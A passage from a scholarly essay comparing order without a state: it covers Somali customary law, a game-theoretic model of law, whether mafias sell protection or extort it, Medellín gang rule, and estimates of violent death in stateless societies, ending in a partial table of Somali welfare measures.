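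The traditional compensation for killing a man is 100 camels. After a killing, elders from the killer's side usually go at once to ask the victim's group to hold back while they talk. Elders from both sides, often with some from a neutral group, then hear the case in the open, traditionally under a tree. They establish what happened, recall how earlier elders dealt with similar cases, and decide what one group owes the other. Wounds and insults have their own rates. In towns people often pay in money, but they may still reckon the debt in camels.

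In a group of 1,000 men, 100 camels comes to one camel for every ten men, though close relatives often pay more than distant ones. The killer therefore pays little of this himself, and his relatives, like those of a Nuer killer, have good reason to control him. If he keeps causing trouble, they may take his animals or make him pay alone. As a last resort they can disown him, and then nobody will pay for what he does or avenge him if someone kills him. This resembles Icelandic outlawry, except that his relatives impose it.

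Within a group, elders can put considerable pressure on a man who ignores their decision. Between groups, the loser pays mainly because it expects revenge if it refuses or wants to stay on good terms with its neighbours. Lewis found that a group's ability to collect what others owed it therefore depended partly on how many fighting men it had. He worked under British rule, when district officers kept written copies of many of these agreements and could punish a group that broke the peace. His account shows how Somalis divided responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that elders could keep order without outside help.

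### Women and minorities under xeer

Under xeer, the compensation for killing a woman is traditionally 50 camels, half the compensation for a man. Women do not normally sit as judges, and male relatives speak for them and receive what is due. Elders have often treated rape as a wrong against the woman's family and settled it with a payment to her male relatives, and sometimes by having her marry the man who raped her. Families have also given a bride to the other side to seal the end of a feud. Two groups can make peace this way at the expense of a woman who had no say in the agreement. Xeer does give women some protection in war, when fighters are supposed to spare them, along with children, the old, religious men and peace envoys.

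Minorities do badly for a different reason. Occupational castes such as the Gaboye, and the farming communities known as Somali Bantu, often have few armed men, so a strong clan can refuse to pay them compensation at little risk. Minority Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, described this problem in *No Redress* (2010). Some weak groups attach themselves to a stronger clan, which demands compensation on their behalf. This is much like selling a claim to an Icelandic chieftain, and the protector can likewise keep part of the payment or expect obedience in return.

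### Xeer since the state collapsed

The Somali government fell in January 1991, and militia leaders known as warlords divided much of the south between them. They recruited largely by clan, so elders could sometimes negotiate with them and arrange truces. But young men armed and paid by a warlord depended less on their relatives' goodwill, so elders found them harder to control. Elders had more success in the north-west. At a long conference in Borama in 1993, they agreed on peace terms and on a government for Somaliland, which had declared independence two years earlier. A council of elders became the upper house of its parliament.

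In Mogadishu, clan leaders and businessmen began to support Islamic courts in the mid-1990s. Unlike councils of elders, these courts had their own militias to arrest people and carry out sentences. At first, most tried only members of one clan, since trying a man from another could start a feud. In 2006 an alliance of the courts drove the warlords out of Mogadishu, and Ethiopian troops drove out the alliance at the end of that year. Andre Le Sage's *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (2005) describes people choosing between elders, Islamic courts and what remained of the state's courts, depending on which they expected to give them the best result.

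People still choose in this way, although Somalia has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012. Police often release a suspect once elders have agreed on compensation. The regional authorities of Puntland and Somaliland passed laws in 2016 and 2018 respectively to bring rape cases into state courts, but elders still settle many of them. By the early 2020s, residents of government-held parts of Mogadishu were taking land disputes to courts run by al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group. Its judges had a reputation for being quick and less corrupt, and losers were afraid to disobey them. Many of these residents evidently wanted an enforcer who could make a strong clan pay, even if that enforcer was brutal.

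Elders still can't always contain a dispute between well-armed clans. In June 2024 dozens of people died in fighting over land in the central region of Galgaduud. Xeer has outlasted several governments and would-be governments, but mostly because elders shared the work of settling disputes with them.

### How a judgment coordinates punishment

Icelandic judges and Somali elders could seldom force a strong party to obey, but by announcing who was in the wrong, they could lead many separate people to act against the same party. An Icelander who heard that a man was a full outlaw knew he could refuse him food or even kill him, and that others knew it too. When Somali elders announce that one group owes another 100 camels, members of the debtor group know they must all contribute and whom to blame.

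In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast develop this idea into a general model of law. They imagine two buyers who deal with the same seller round after round. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something that one buyer considers worthless. A buyer can respond only by refusing to buy in the next round. If one buyer refuses, the seller loses less than he saved by cheating, but if both refuse, he loses more. The buyers therefore have to act together to deter him, even when only one of them has been cheated.

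The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Each has opinions about this that neither the seller nor the other buyer can observe. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add to their model a public institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It has no power to punish anyone, but both buyers can use its decisions to tell when to boycott the seller.

Each buyer must still find it worthwhile to join a boycott over someone else's loss. Suppose that he values the goods at V, pays a price P in advance, and would be cheated in a share θ of rounds if nothing deterred the seller. Let r be the share of those wrongs that the institution also condemns. By joining a boycott he gives up one round's expected profit, (1 − θ)V − P. If that keeps the threat alive, he gains θrV on average in every later round. If he is sure that the other buyer will join too, and δ is the weight on the future,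 a boycott pays when

δθrV/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − θ)V − P.

If V is 10, P is 6 and θ is 0.2, the condition simplifies to r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A buyer with a δ of 0.9 will support the institution if it condemns at least one in nine of the acts he regards as cheating. If δ is only 0.5, it must condemn them all. People who care about the future can therefore support a law they often disagree with, because the alternative is no deterrence.

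The model also explains why buyers boycott a seller after the harm is done. If one buyer fails to join, the other buyer and the seller conclude that he no longer thinks the law is worth supporting. They stop expecting boycotts, and the seller is free to cheat both buyers. Each buyer joins the boycott to preserve that expectation, so nobody has to punish him for failing to join.

Hadfield and Weingast derive from this several features that philosophers usually associate with the rule of law. Rules must be public, clear and fairly stable, or people can't predict what others will punish. They must also be general enough to apply to new cases. When rules are ambiguous, someone must make the final decision, and do so impartially. People must be able to argue their side, or they couldn't expect the law to account for harms only they know about. Their *Law without the State* (2013) applies the model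 to historical cases and gives the Icelandic Lawspeaker as an example of an authority who settled what the law was but didn't enforce it.

The model fits Iceland less well in a dispute between chieftains. Buyers in the model owe the seller nothing and risk only a round's profit by punishing him. A follower of Einarr who acted on the sentence against him would have betrayed his own chieftain and might have had to fight him. Sigurðsson reports that a chieftain had to support his friends whatever the merits of their case, because otherwise his other friends would doubt him. Everyone at the Althing could know that the courts had condemned both Einarr and Sturla, but that did not make their supporters desert them. The arbitrators succeeded in 1172 by finding terms both sides could accept.

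Xeer, Somali customary law, relies on loyalty among kin. A Somali can stand by a kinsman and still help pay for what he did, so the elders don't have to ask anyone to abandon him. This works only while the victims' group is strong enough to make refusing to pay look dangerous.

The buyers in the model can't ignore each other's interests, because a boycott fails unless both take part. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the law must protect everyone essential to enforcement, but note that it need not protect anyone else. Icelandic farmers could enforce their law without the help of vagrants, and strong Somali clans can usually enforce theirs without the Gaboye.

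## Do mafias sell protection or extort it?

A poor Icelander could hand his claim to a chieftain, and a weak Somali group can attach itself to a strong clan. In both cases, those with armed men help those without them and take something in return. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that Sicilian mafiosi turned this kind of help into an industry, and he defines the mafia as a business that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Critics think this definition is too favorable to the mafia, since many customers pay mainly so that it will leave them alone.

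*Mafia* (Gambetta 2000), an essay first published in 1988, traces the Sicilian mafia partly to distrust. Under Spanish and later Bourbon rule, Sicilians could not rely on the law to be fair or to protect them. Without a dependable way to sue a cheat, they came to distrust almost everyone outside a small circle of relatives and friends. The new Italian state, which took over the island in 1860, did not solve the problem. But distrust alone did not produce a mafia. Where people had little chance of getting ahead, they stayed poor and kept to themselves, while mafias grew where an ambitious man could get ahead by shutting out his rivals.

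### What a mafioso sells

Gambetta's best example is a Naples coachman's complaint, published in 1863. The coachman had bought a horse that slipped on slopes, was scared of bells and had just crashed into a flock of sheep. A member of the camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the mafia, used to watch over the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman called him "a great gentleman" who would have prevented the sale if he had not been in jail.

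A seller knows more about his horse than a buyer does, and this can stop honest people from trading. Suppose a sound horse is worth 100 to a buyer and 70 to its owner, while a bad horse is worth 20 to the buyer. If half the horses are bad and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most 60, so nobody with a sound horse will sell. If a guarantor vouches for a sound horse, it can sell for 85. Buyer and seller each gain 15, so both can afford to pay the guarantor.

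The seller may also be paying the guarantor to steer customers to him instead of other sellers. Gambetta thinks a mafioso usually vouches for only a few sellers in a market. If he vouched for all of them, he could not check every sale, and sellers who hadn't paid would benefit from the market's good name. Buyers might also begin to trust the sellers themselves and stop needing him.

Mafiosi also charge to collect debts, settle disputes and recover stolen goods. In *Mafia Emergence* (2016), the anthropologist Jane Schneider, a critic of Gambetta, summarises his interviews with Palermo tradesmen. Mafiosi helped traders in flowers, fish and farm produce, and the owners of radio taxis, to keep out competitors. They also served pickpockets by driving rival thieves off their patch, finding buyers for what they stole, and sometimes returning it to its owner for a fee. People in illegal trades especially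 need such services because they can't take disputes to court.

A customer who pays a mafia to keep out competitors is paying for harm to someone else. In Hong Kong, minibus drivers under the protection of the triads, the local mafias, benefited when young men slashed the tyres of competing drivers. The slashing could fairly be described as both a service the protected drivers had bought and an attack by gangsters on their competitors.

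### A reputation for violence

A mafioso's most valuable asset is a reputation for violence, because it saves him from having to use much. Gambetta relies heavily on an 1876 study of Sicily by Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner, who wrote that fame was enough. *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Bandiera 2002) quotes a former estate manager who hired a mafioso as a guard, after which cattle thieves stayed away. The guard rarely visited. He had let people know that he was watching the estate, and he could do the same for a dozen others with little extra effort.

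Customers also depend on reputation because they can't test protection before they need it. *Is Sicily the future of Russia?* (1994), a study of the early Russian mafia, mentions a boy in Moscow who sold cans of de-icer, passing them off as gas for stopping thieves. A man can similarly sell protection by pretending to have dangerous friends. Gambetta thinks mafia symbols and rituals work partly as trademarks that make such impostors easier to spot.

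Carrying out violence has drawbacks for mafiosi, and too much of it can destroy the silence they depend on. In the 1980s, after other mafiosi had murdered half his family, Tommaso Buscetta told investigators everything he knew, and prosecutors put nearly 500 people on trial in Palermo.

A protector's reputation for violence is equally useful for extortion. If a man is known to shoot cattle thieves, a farmer who has never lost a cow may still be afraid to refuse him payment. Even an honest protector therefore always has the means to extort.

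A mafioso also has a reason not to make the market too safe. Among the Maghribi traders, reliable news about cheats made it easier for everyone to trade. But a mafioso loses business if people can find out for themselves whom to trust. The Neapolitan coachman admitted that the camorrista had once helped him sell a blind horse as a good one. Perhaps the buyer was a stranger who would never come back. Gambetta also suggests that the camorrista was reminding everyone what happens to people who buy without him. On this view, a protector gains from "regulated injections of distrust".

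It may be sensible for each customer to pay, since he needs a decent horse today and can't reform the market by himself. Gambetta thinks the combined result was a disaster for southern Italy, with high murder rates, expensive transactions and poor goods. The system lasted, partly because people who disliked the mafia were more likely to emigrate, leaving fewer opponents.

### How protecting one estate endangers the next

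Bandiera identifies another reason why people may buy protection that makes them worse off as a group. A guard on one estate drives thieves to neighbouring estates, whose owners then need guards more than before.

In an invented example, thieves steal 100 a year from one of ten estates. They always choose an unprotected estate, and steal nothing if every estate is protected. If no one buys protection, each owner can expect to lose 10 a year. An unprotected owner's expected loss rises as more of his neighbours buy protection.

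| Other estates protected | Expected loss of an unprotected owner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 50 |
| 9 | 100 |

Protecting all ten estates saves their owners a total of 100 a year. But each owner will pay up to 100 for protection once the other nine have bought it. If the fee is 50, the owners together pay 500 a year to prevent a total loss of 100. No owner gains by dropping out alone, since he would save 50 and lose 100.

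A fee of 50 would have been a bad bargain at the start, when protection saved an owner only 10, so the protector has to start with a low fee. If he signs up one owner at a time and charges each what that owner then expects to lose, he collects 10 from the first, about 11 from the second, and so on up to 100 from the last. The total is 293 in the first year, and he can charge more when the fees are due again.

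Suppose instead that thieves never go away and steal 100 from one of the ten owners even when all are protected. If all ten pay a fee of only 5, each is worse off than if none had paid, because he still expects to lose 10. Yet each owner does better to pay, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and close to how Bandiera describes the position of Sicilian landowners.

In her model, the protector earns most when he can defend all but one estate's worth of property. If he could defend it all, protecting one owner would not leave another exposed, and owners would stop bidding against each other. So some thefts continue even where every owner pays, and the mafia might arrange a few itself.

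### Where the Sicilian mafia arose

The law was weak all over nineteenth-century Sicily, but mafiosi were active in some towns and not in others. Economists have used this variation to test what created the demand for them.

Bandiera's explanation is the division of land. Until 1812, barons owned most of the land and kept private armies to guard it. After feudalism was abolished, the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. To protect them, the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, many of whom were former bandits. The barons' guards could now work for anyone who paid.

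She tested this on 70 towns in the west of the island, using a parliamentary survey of 1881. Prosecutors had described how active the mafia was, and mayors how big most landholdings were. The mafia was clearly active in only 3 of the 15 towns with mainly large estates, but in about half of the others. On a scale from 0 (no mafia) to 3 (a very strong one), towns with divided land scored about 0.6 or 0.7 higher, though the margin of error was wide and in one version of the estimate just included zero. Bandiera had no figures for banditry or for landowners who lived elsewhere. Policing may also have been worse where land was divided, because big landowners were better at lobbying for it.

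In *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico, Isopi and Olsson used judges' answers to the same inquiry for 127 towns across the whole island. They found that growing oranges and lemons was the best predictor of mafia presence, and that no other crop or industry had a consistent effect. Foreign demand for citrus was booming, but only some land was suitable, and groves were expensive to start because the trees took years to grow and needed walls around them. Established growers therefore made large profits, which attracted thieves. Divided land also predicted the mafia to some extent in these data. Large plantations did too, though less clearly, and that result fits poorly with Bandiera's explanation.

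Buonanno and co-authors found that the mafia was much more common in 1900 where there were sulphur mines. They relied on the reports of a police officer, Antonino Cutrera. Dimico and colleagues object that the mafia had spread to new towns in the two decades between the inquiry and Cutrera's book, so his data reflect its growth more than its origins. Still, sulphur was another valuable export, and the finding fits the idea that mafias appear where there is something worth stealing.

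In *Weak States*, Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca studied a different kind of customer. A severe drought in 1893 helped spread the Fasci, a socialist peasant movement, in the towns it hit hardest. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to mafiosi to resist the peasants' demands, and by 1900 the mafia was stronger in those towns. Nobody chose where the drought would hit, so this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of towns with different crops. It assumes that the drought strengthened the mafia only through the Fasci, but hunger may also have increased theft, and with it the demand for protection. In the following decades, towns where the mafia had grown because of the Fasci had lower literacy, worse public services and less competitive elections.

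These studies agree fairly well that mafias arise where the state is weak and there is something valuable to protect. They help much less in deciding whether mafiosi protected people or preyed on them, because a lemon grove's value attracts guards, thieves and extortionists alike. According to Dimico and colleagues, the earliest account of how the mafia operated came from a victim, a Dr Galati, who complained in 1872 that men were using violence to make him sell his lemon grove outside Palermo.

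### Politics, brotherhood and fear

Gambetta's critics argue that a theory of buyers and sellers leaves out the mafia's friends in the state. Schneider describes five banquets that her husband and fellow researcher, Peter Schneider, attended in western Sicily in the 1960s. Mafiosi had organised them to celebrate a peace between some butchers and a meat wholesaler. The guests included a mayor, two priests and the vet who was supposed to inspect livestock before slaughter. Italian scholars call such ties the *intreccio*, or interweaving.

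Mafiosi also had ties to national politicians. Emanuele Notarbartolo, a former director of the Bank of Sicily who had exposed a ring of fraudulent traders, was murdered in 1893. A member of parliament who protected the mafiosi in his district was convicted in the case, but Italy's highest court overturned the conviction after well-placed friends intervened. After the Second World War, mafiosi delivered votes to the Christian Democrats, the party that dominated Italy's governments, and two cousins with mafia ties held the contract to collect taxes for all of Sicily.

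If officials shield mafiosi from arrest, part of what the mafia sells is the officials' willingness to look away, so it does more than fill a gap left by the state. Gambetta's 1988 essay acknowledges that elected politicians found it hard to resist people who controlled votes, but he treats the state mainly as weak or busy elsewhere. Schneider prefers an account in which states and mafias accommodate each other from the start, each getting something it needs.

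The criminologist Letizia Paoli makes a different objection in *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003). A ritual makes new members of the Sicilian mafia brothers for life, and she argues that their groups have used this bond for many purposes, including profit, political power and mutual aid. In her view, protection can't define mafiosi because it is only one of the things they do. Schneider likewise thinks Gambetta underrates ritual when he calls it a trademark, because it also helps members feel part of an honourable elite while they commit violent acts. If people stopped needing protection, a firm that sold nothing else would shrink, while a brotherhood would look for something else to do.

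The objection most directly about extortion comes from research on post-Soviet Russia. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey accepts that the sudden arrival of private property created a demand for protection. But she argues that the protectors lived by constantly threatening people, and that this drove them to expand well beyond what anyone had asked for.

One of her own cases shows how hard it is to separate selling protection from extorting it. When the state bus service in the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude collapsed in 1991, unemployed people with cars and vans rushed to carry passengers. Groups of former wrestlers claimed the routes, charged the drivers and punished those who drank or neglected their vehicles. This service was better than the Soviet buses. But as more drivers wanted to work the routes, the wrestlers charged more, and drivers who worked without permission risked a beating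 or sand in the petrol tank.

Some Russian customers looked for protectors. *Is Sicily the future of Russia?* mentions the managers of a Moscow disco who reportedly asked for protection and agreed to pay $1,200 a month. A businessman in St Petersburg told gangster friends that someone had stolen a million roubles from his safe, and got the money back within three days. But in the market at Perm, an industrial city in the Urals, kiosk owners who did not pay risked a beating or a fire. Schneider takes these details from Federico Varese, who broadly shares Gambetta's theory, so Gambetta's supporters also report plenty of fear.

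### A test for extortion

To tell protection from extortion, it helps to ask who causes the harm people pay to avoid, and what happens to those who refuse to pay.

| Main source of the harm | A refuser only loses the service | The protector attacks a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| **Other people** | Sale of protection | Compulsory protection, rather like a tax |
| **The protector** | Disguised extortion, such as selling guards against thefts he secretly arranges | Open extortion |

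Compulsory protection combines a real service with extortion. Suppose a shopkeeper would willingly pay 20 a month to keep burglars away, but pays the mafia 50 because he fears it will otherwise break his windows. The first 20 pays for the service, and the other 30 is extortion.

The test is hard to apply because a customer may not know who sent the thieves. Franchetti thought that where violent men dominate most dealings, nobody can draw a clear line between avoiding harm from them and gaining their friendship, because the same payment does both.

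Bandiera's externality is another difficulty. In the example of the ten estates, the protector never touches an owner who refuses, and the thieves don't work for him. By both questions this is an honest sale, yet the owners pay 500 to prevent a loss of 100. A third question is therefore whether the customers would be better off if the protector disappeared. All ten owners together would be, although an individual owner would not be better off if only his own protection ended.

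The best figures on what Sicilian businesses pay the mafia come from *The economics of extortion* (Balletta and Lavezzi, 2023). Its database covers the *pizzo*, the regular payment to the mafia, between 1987 and 2007, and draws mainly on court documents. For 120 limited companies, Balletta and Lavezzi could compare the monthly payment with the firm's accounts. A firm twice the size of another paid only about 7 per cent more, so the mafia took about 40 per cent of the operating profits of small firms and about 2 per cent of those of large ones.

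Balletta and Lavezzi explain the nearly flat charge as a tax by an organisation that can't see a firm's true profits and punishes anyone who won't pay. An honest guard might also charge a small shop and a large one much the same, so the flat charge doesn't prove extortion. The share of profits is stronger evidence. Few small shopkeepers would willingly give up two-fifths of their profits for a guard unless they expected to lose more without one. The cases come from police investigations, though, so they may not be typical of everyone who paid.

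### Gang rule in Medellín

Court records show what people paid but rarely what they thought they were getting. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) asked customers directly in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city. Medellín has a well-funded government and a fairly professional police force, but it also has about 350 small gangs, called *combos*, in nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. A combo typically has 15 to 40 salaried members and makes most of its money by selling drugs. Many combos also break up fights, punish thieves and collect debts.

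In 2019 the researchers surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. They asked how often the state and the combo stepped in when various things went wrong, and scored the answers from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Problem | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Domestic violence | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Two drunks fight in the street | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Someone is mugged | 0.39 | 0.41 |
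| Someone refuses to pay a big debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The state did more on average, but in 31 per cent of neighbourhoods residents said the combo was more responsive. They also found it easier to contact and quicker to arrive. Combos work on public holidays, and they can do things the police can't, such as throwing an abusive husband out of the neighbourhood. But some openly side with whoever hires them or has the best connections, and residents have little say in the rules.

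Many combos charge a weekly fee, known as a *vacuna*, or vaccine. Residents who paid it typically gave about $1 a week, and businesses about $2, roughly 3 per cent of their profits. In neighbourhoods with a fee, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they paid it. Of the businesses, 89 per cent disapproved of the fee, but only 27 per cent thought it was too high, while 54 per cent thought the city's taxes were too high.

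About half of respondents expected threats or assaults if someone refused to pay. The rest expected only that the combo would stop protecting that person. By the first question of the test, combos extort in some places and sell protection in others. Forty-six per cent of respondents agreed that the neighbourhood would be better off without the combo, and some of the others feared what might replace it.

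Combos also treat outsiders worse than residents. Most charge heavy fees to bus lines and delivery drivers from elsewhere and seldom give them anything in return, which is plain extortion. Residents can hide gang members from the police or report them, so the gang has a reason to treat residents well. One member said his combo avoided charging grocers who seemed likely to go to the police. Hadfield and Weingast's model of law similarly implies that rules need to protect only the people whose help the enforcers need.

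### What gangs did when the state came closer

If gangs provide order because the state doesn't, they should provide less of it where the state provides more. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a change in Medellín's internal borders. In 1987 the city went from 6 districts to 16, and each new district got its own police station and offices for settling disputes. Some blocks therefore had to use more distant offices than blocks just across the new border. Over the next thirty years the city spent far more on security, and the blocks closer to their offices were better placed to benefit.

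The researchers compared pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of a border. In 2019, residents of blocks 400 metres closer to the state's offices reported about 11 per cent more help from the state, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported about 24 per cent more help from the combo, because the gangs had responded to the state by governing more.

Gang leaders explained in interviews that fights and robberies bring the police, who frighten away drug buyers and may seize the drugs. One member said that "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us". Combos near a police station have the most to fear from disorder, so they work hardest to prevent it. The survey supports this, because the gangs' response was strongest in places well suited to selling drugs and almost absent in the least suitable ones.

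The leaders also said that good government made residents loyal, but the survey did not support this. In neighbourhoods near drug markets, residents of blocks closer to the state trusted the gangs less, even though the gangs did more for them. An important limitation of the whole study is that the researchers had to assume that the new borders did not follow gang territory, because nobody recorded which blocks had gangs before 1987.

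The city has also tried to compete with the gangs more directly. For 20 months it sent many more staff and services, but not more police, to 40 neighbourhoods, in an experiment that Blattman, Duncan and colleagues report in *Statebuilding in the City*. On average, security and residents' opinion of the state barely changed. An earlier version of *Gang rule* reports that gang rule did not decrease either.

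The averages combined very different results from different neighbourhoods. In *Civilian alternatives to policing*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2022) found that where the state had been fairly strong to begin with, city staff did what they had promised, crime fell and people's opinion of the state improved. Where it had been weak, staff came only occasionally and opinions of the government got worse. Residents there still had good reason to ask the combo to collect a debt.

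Medellín's gangs are therefore weak evidence that protectors would keep order without a sovereign, because they keep much of that order to avoid attracting the police. Blattman and colleagues cite research showing that gangs in El Salvador, by contrast, have charged people heavily while settling few disputes and providing little or no order. El Salvador has almost no retail drug trade, so its gangs had few drug sales to lose when disorder brought the police.

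## How violent are societies without a sovereign?

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that people without a state killed each other far more often than people in modern states do. The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), estimating that about 15 per cent of prehistoric people died in war. If that is right, arrangements such as feuds and customary law probably left people in much more danger than most states do. Critics reply that the figures come from unusually violent places.

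### What a killing rate measures

Researchers usually count violent deaths per 100,000 people per year. In a band of 100 people, one killing in 20 years is one death in 2,000 person-years, or 50 per 100,000 a year. The most violent countries today have about 30 homicides per 100,000, according to *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?* (Thomson and Halstead, 2023). A band with only one killing in a generation can therefore have a higher rate than any country today.

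Rates of killing in small groups are unstable. Suppose that a band of 100 people has a true risk of 50 killings per 100,000 people a year, or an average of one killing every 20 years. By chance alone, about 37 per cent of 20-year periods would have no killings, 37 per cent would have one and 26 per cent would have two or more. A perfectly accurate count could thus give an annual rate of 0, 50, or 100 and above. An anthropologist who stayed for two years would probably see no killings, but a single one would put the rate at 500. Real figures vary even more because one raid can kill several people.

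Some writers give violent deaths as a share of all deaths, which is easy to confuse with a rate. In a typical forager society, about 3 per cent of people die each year. If 15 per cent of those deaths are violent, the rate of violent death is 450 per 100,000 people per year. In the world today, about 0.8 per cent of people die each year, so the same share would mean a rate of 120.

Oka and colleagues, quoted in Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019), argue that large societies may have lower rates of violent death because they can't send as large a share of their people to fight, not because their people are more peaceful. A band of 100 can send 25 men on a raid, but a country of 100 million could hardly supply 25 million soldiers. Even if they are right, the rate is still the right measure of a person's own risk of dying violently.

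### The figures and where they come from

Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) traced the figures of Keeley, Pinker and others back to their sources. This is a selection.

| Society | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kato, California, 1840s | 1,450 | A study of a war |
| Goilala, New Guinea | 550 | 29 deaths in 35 years among about 150 people |
| Murngin, Australia | 330 | About 200 deaths in 20 years among 3,000 people |
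| !Kung, Kalahari desert | 42, then 29 | Before and after a state took firm control |
| Central Mexico, 1419–1519 | 250 | An estimate for a society with a state |
| Germany, 1900–1990 | 160 | Keeley's calculation for a period with two world wars |
| World, twentieth century | 60 | 180 million deaths in wars and genocides, in an average population of 3 billion |

Most of the stateless societies in the review have higher rates of violent death than most of the states, but the two groups overlap. Germans in the twentieth century were more likely to die by violence than the !Kung were before any state controlled them. Some of the figures are also less precise than they appear. The ethnographer who studied the Murngin counted 100 deaths in war, then doubled the number because he was sure he had missed some.

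For prehistory, archaeologists infer violent deaths from weapon points lodged in bone, unhealed fractures and marks of scalping. Pinker's 15 per cent is the average for 21 cases. Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, checked the original reports on these cases and removed one with no violent deaths, three with only one each, and three that duplicated other cases, which left 14.

Three of the seven cases that Ferguson removed had rates below 3 per cent, so removing them does not lower the average. His better argument is that the remaining cases are unusually violent. The highest figure, 60 per cent, comes from a single massacre at Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed nearly 500 farming villagers in the fourteenth century. On the southern Plains before the year 500, only one of 173 skeletons shows signs of a violent death. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, the excavator counted 24 of 59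 people as victims because pieces of worked stone lay in or near their bones. A stricter count found four victims among 41 fairly complete skeletons.

Our World in Data found no sign that Pinker had left out any of his sources' data. Ferguson could still be right if those sources concentrated on sites with signs of war. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, he also cites a later study in which killings made up only about 2 per cent of deaths in the earliest populations. But researchers who rely on skeletons can also undercount killings, since an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on bone.

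### Foragers, farmers and colonists

Everyone lived by foraging for about 96 per cent of human history, so figures for farmers are weak evidence about most of it. In Pinker's own figures for recent societies, war caused 14 per cent of deaths on average among hunter-gatherers and 24.5 per cent among other groups, most of which also grew crops.

Contact with colonists and states can distort the figures in either direction. One of Pinker's sources counted 46 war deaths among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, but Paraguayans had shot all 46. On the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, an anthropologist reported that murders stopped after the British hanged a man for murder. The anthropologist's figures therefore probably understate how violent the islanders had been before.

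In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Fry and Söderberg compiled accounts of 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies. They concluded that foragers were not especially warlike, because most of the killings happened within groups. In 10 of the societies, no killing involved more than one attacker.

Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, objects that Fry's study recorded no war deaths for a society if the source text described wars but gave no specific number of dead. The study recorded none for the Yukaghir of Siberia, although its source describes warriors seizing an enemy camp and killing the sleeping men. Some 34 per cent of the killings the study counted were between groups, and a reanalysis that left out unclear cases raised this to about 51 per cent. Glowacki (2025) continues the dispute with Fry in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers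 participated in war*.

This dispute is mostly about who killed whom. Fry and Söderberg did not record each society's population or the length of the period, so nobody can calculate a killing rate from their data. They found killings in 18 of the 21 societies, so even a forager society without war was rarely free of killing.

### The best recent compilation

Thomson and Halstead tried to estimate rates of violent death separately for foragers and farmers. They began with 49 mobile, egalitarian forager societies that an anthropologist had chosen as the closest match to life before farming, but found usable killing rates for only eight. The median for those eight was 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, with a range of 6.6 to 330. The median for small-scale farmers was 595. They put the world rate for the twentieth century at about 75, which consists of 60 for wars and genocides plus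 a guess for ordinary homicides.

They also compiled data on 13,732 skeletons from before farming. After adjusting for wounds that leave no trace, they estimated a rate about 1.4 times that of the twentieth century. They warn that the adjustment took a lot of guesswork. More than half the skeletons come from California, and only 154 are more than 14,000 years old.

The eight living societies are a weak sample too. Three are from northern Australia, and their rates rank first, second and fourth. The figure for the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego dates from when their population was collapsing from about 3,000 to 400. Foragers also had no surgeons, so an attack that a modern victim would survive could easily kill them. Thomson and Halstead think it is unclear whether foragers attacked each other more often than people did in the twentieth century, even though a larger share of them died violently.

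Neither the foragers nor most of the farmers had a sovereign, yet the farmers' median rate was nearly five times as high, so the lack of a state can't be the whole explanation for the highest rates. Part of the reason may be that foragers can walk away from a quarrel, while farmers who leave lose their fields and stored food. States govern mostly settled people, so the farmers' median of 595 is a better guide than the foragers' 124 to what a state might prevent. Even the farmers' rate may exaggerate the benefit of a state, because many of the best-known studies come from New Guinea, where war was often intense. The study of African lineages found that the way people organise themselves also matters, among peoples who all now live under states.

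### Iceland's civil wars

Medieval Icelanders were settled farmers, but Friedman's estimate for them is far below 595. In his 1979 article, he calculated the annual death rate from the thirteenth-century chieftains' wars that ended the commonwealth. It was about the same as the United States murder rate when he wrote, which was about 9 per 100,000, or five or six deaths a year in a population of 60,000.

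The estimate depends on sagas, which are mostly about powerful people, so it may leave out many farmhands who died in brawls. But the true rate would reach the foragers' median of 124 only if the sagas omitted more than nine in ten killings. So Icelanders were probably safer than people in most of the stateless societies Keeley listed, even if Friedman's figure is several times too low.

His comparison with the United States is less useful. A kingdom of the same period, such as Norway, would be a better match, since its people had similar weapons and equally poor medicine. The worst years were also more violent than an average over several decades shows. The figure covers only the end of the commonwealth, when a few chieftains were fighting to control the country. Nobody has a comparable count for the earlier centuries, when power was more evenly spread.

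### Somalia before and after 1991

Some economists have asked the broader question of whether people live better without a state. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compared 18 measures of Somali welfare in 1985–90, the last years of Siad Barre's dictatorship, with the same measures in 2000–05, and found that 14 had improved.

| Measure | 1985–90 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years |
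| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 2 | 15 |
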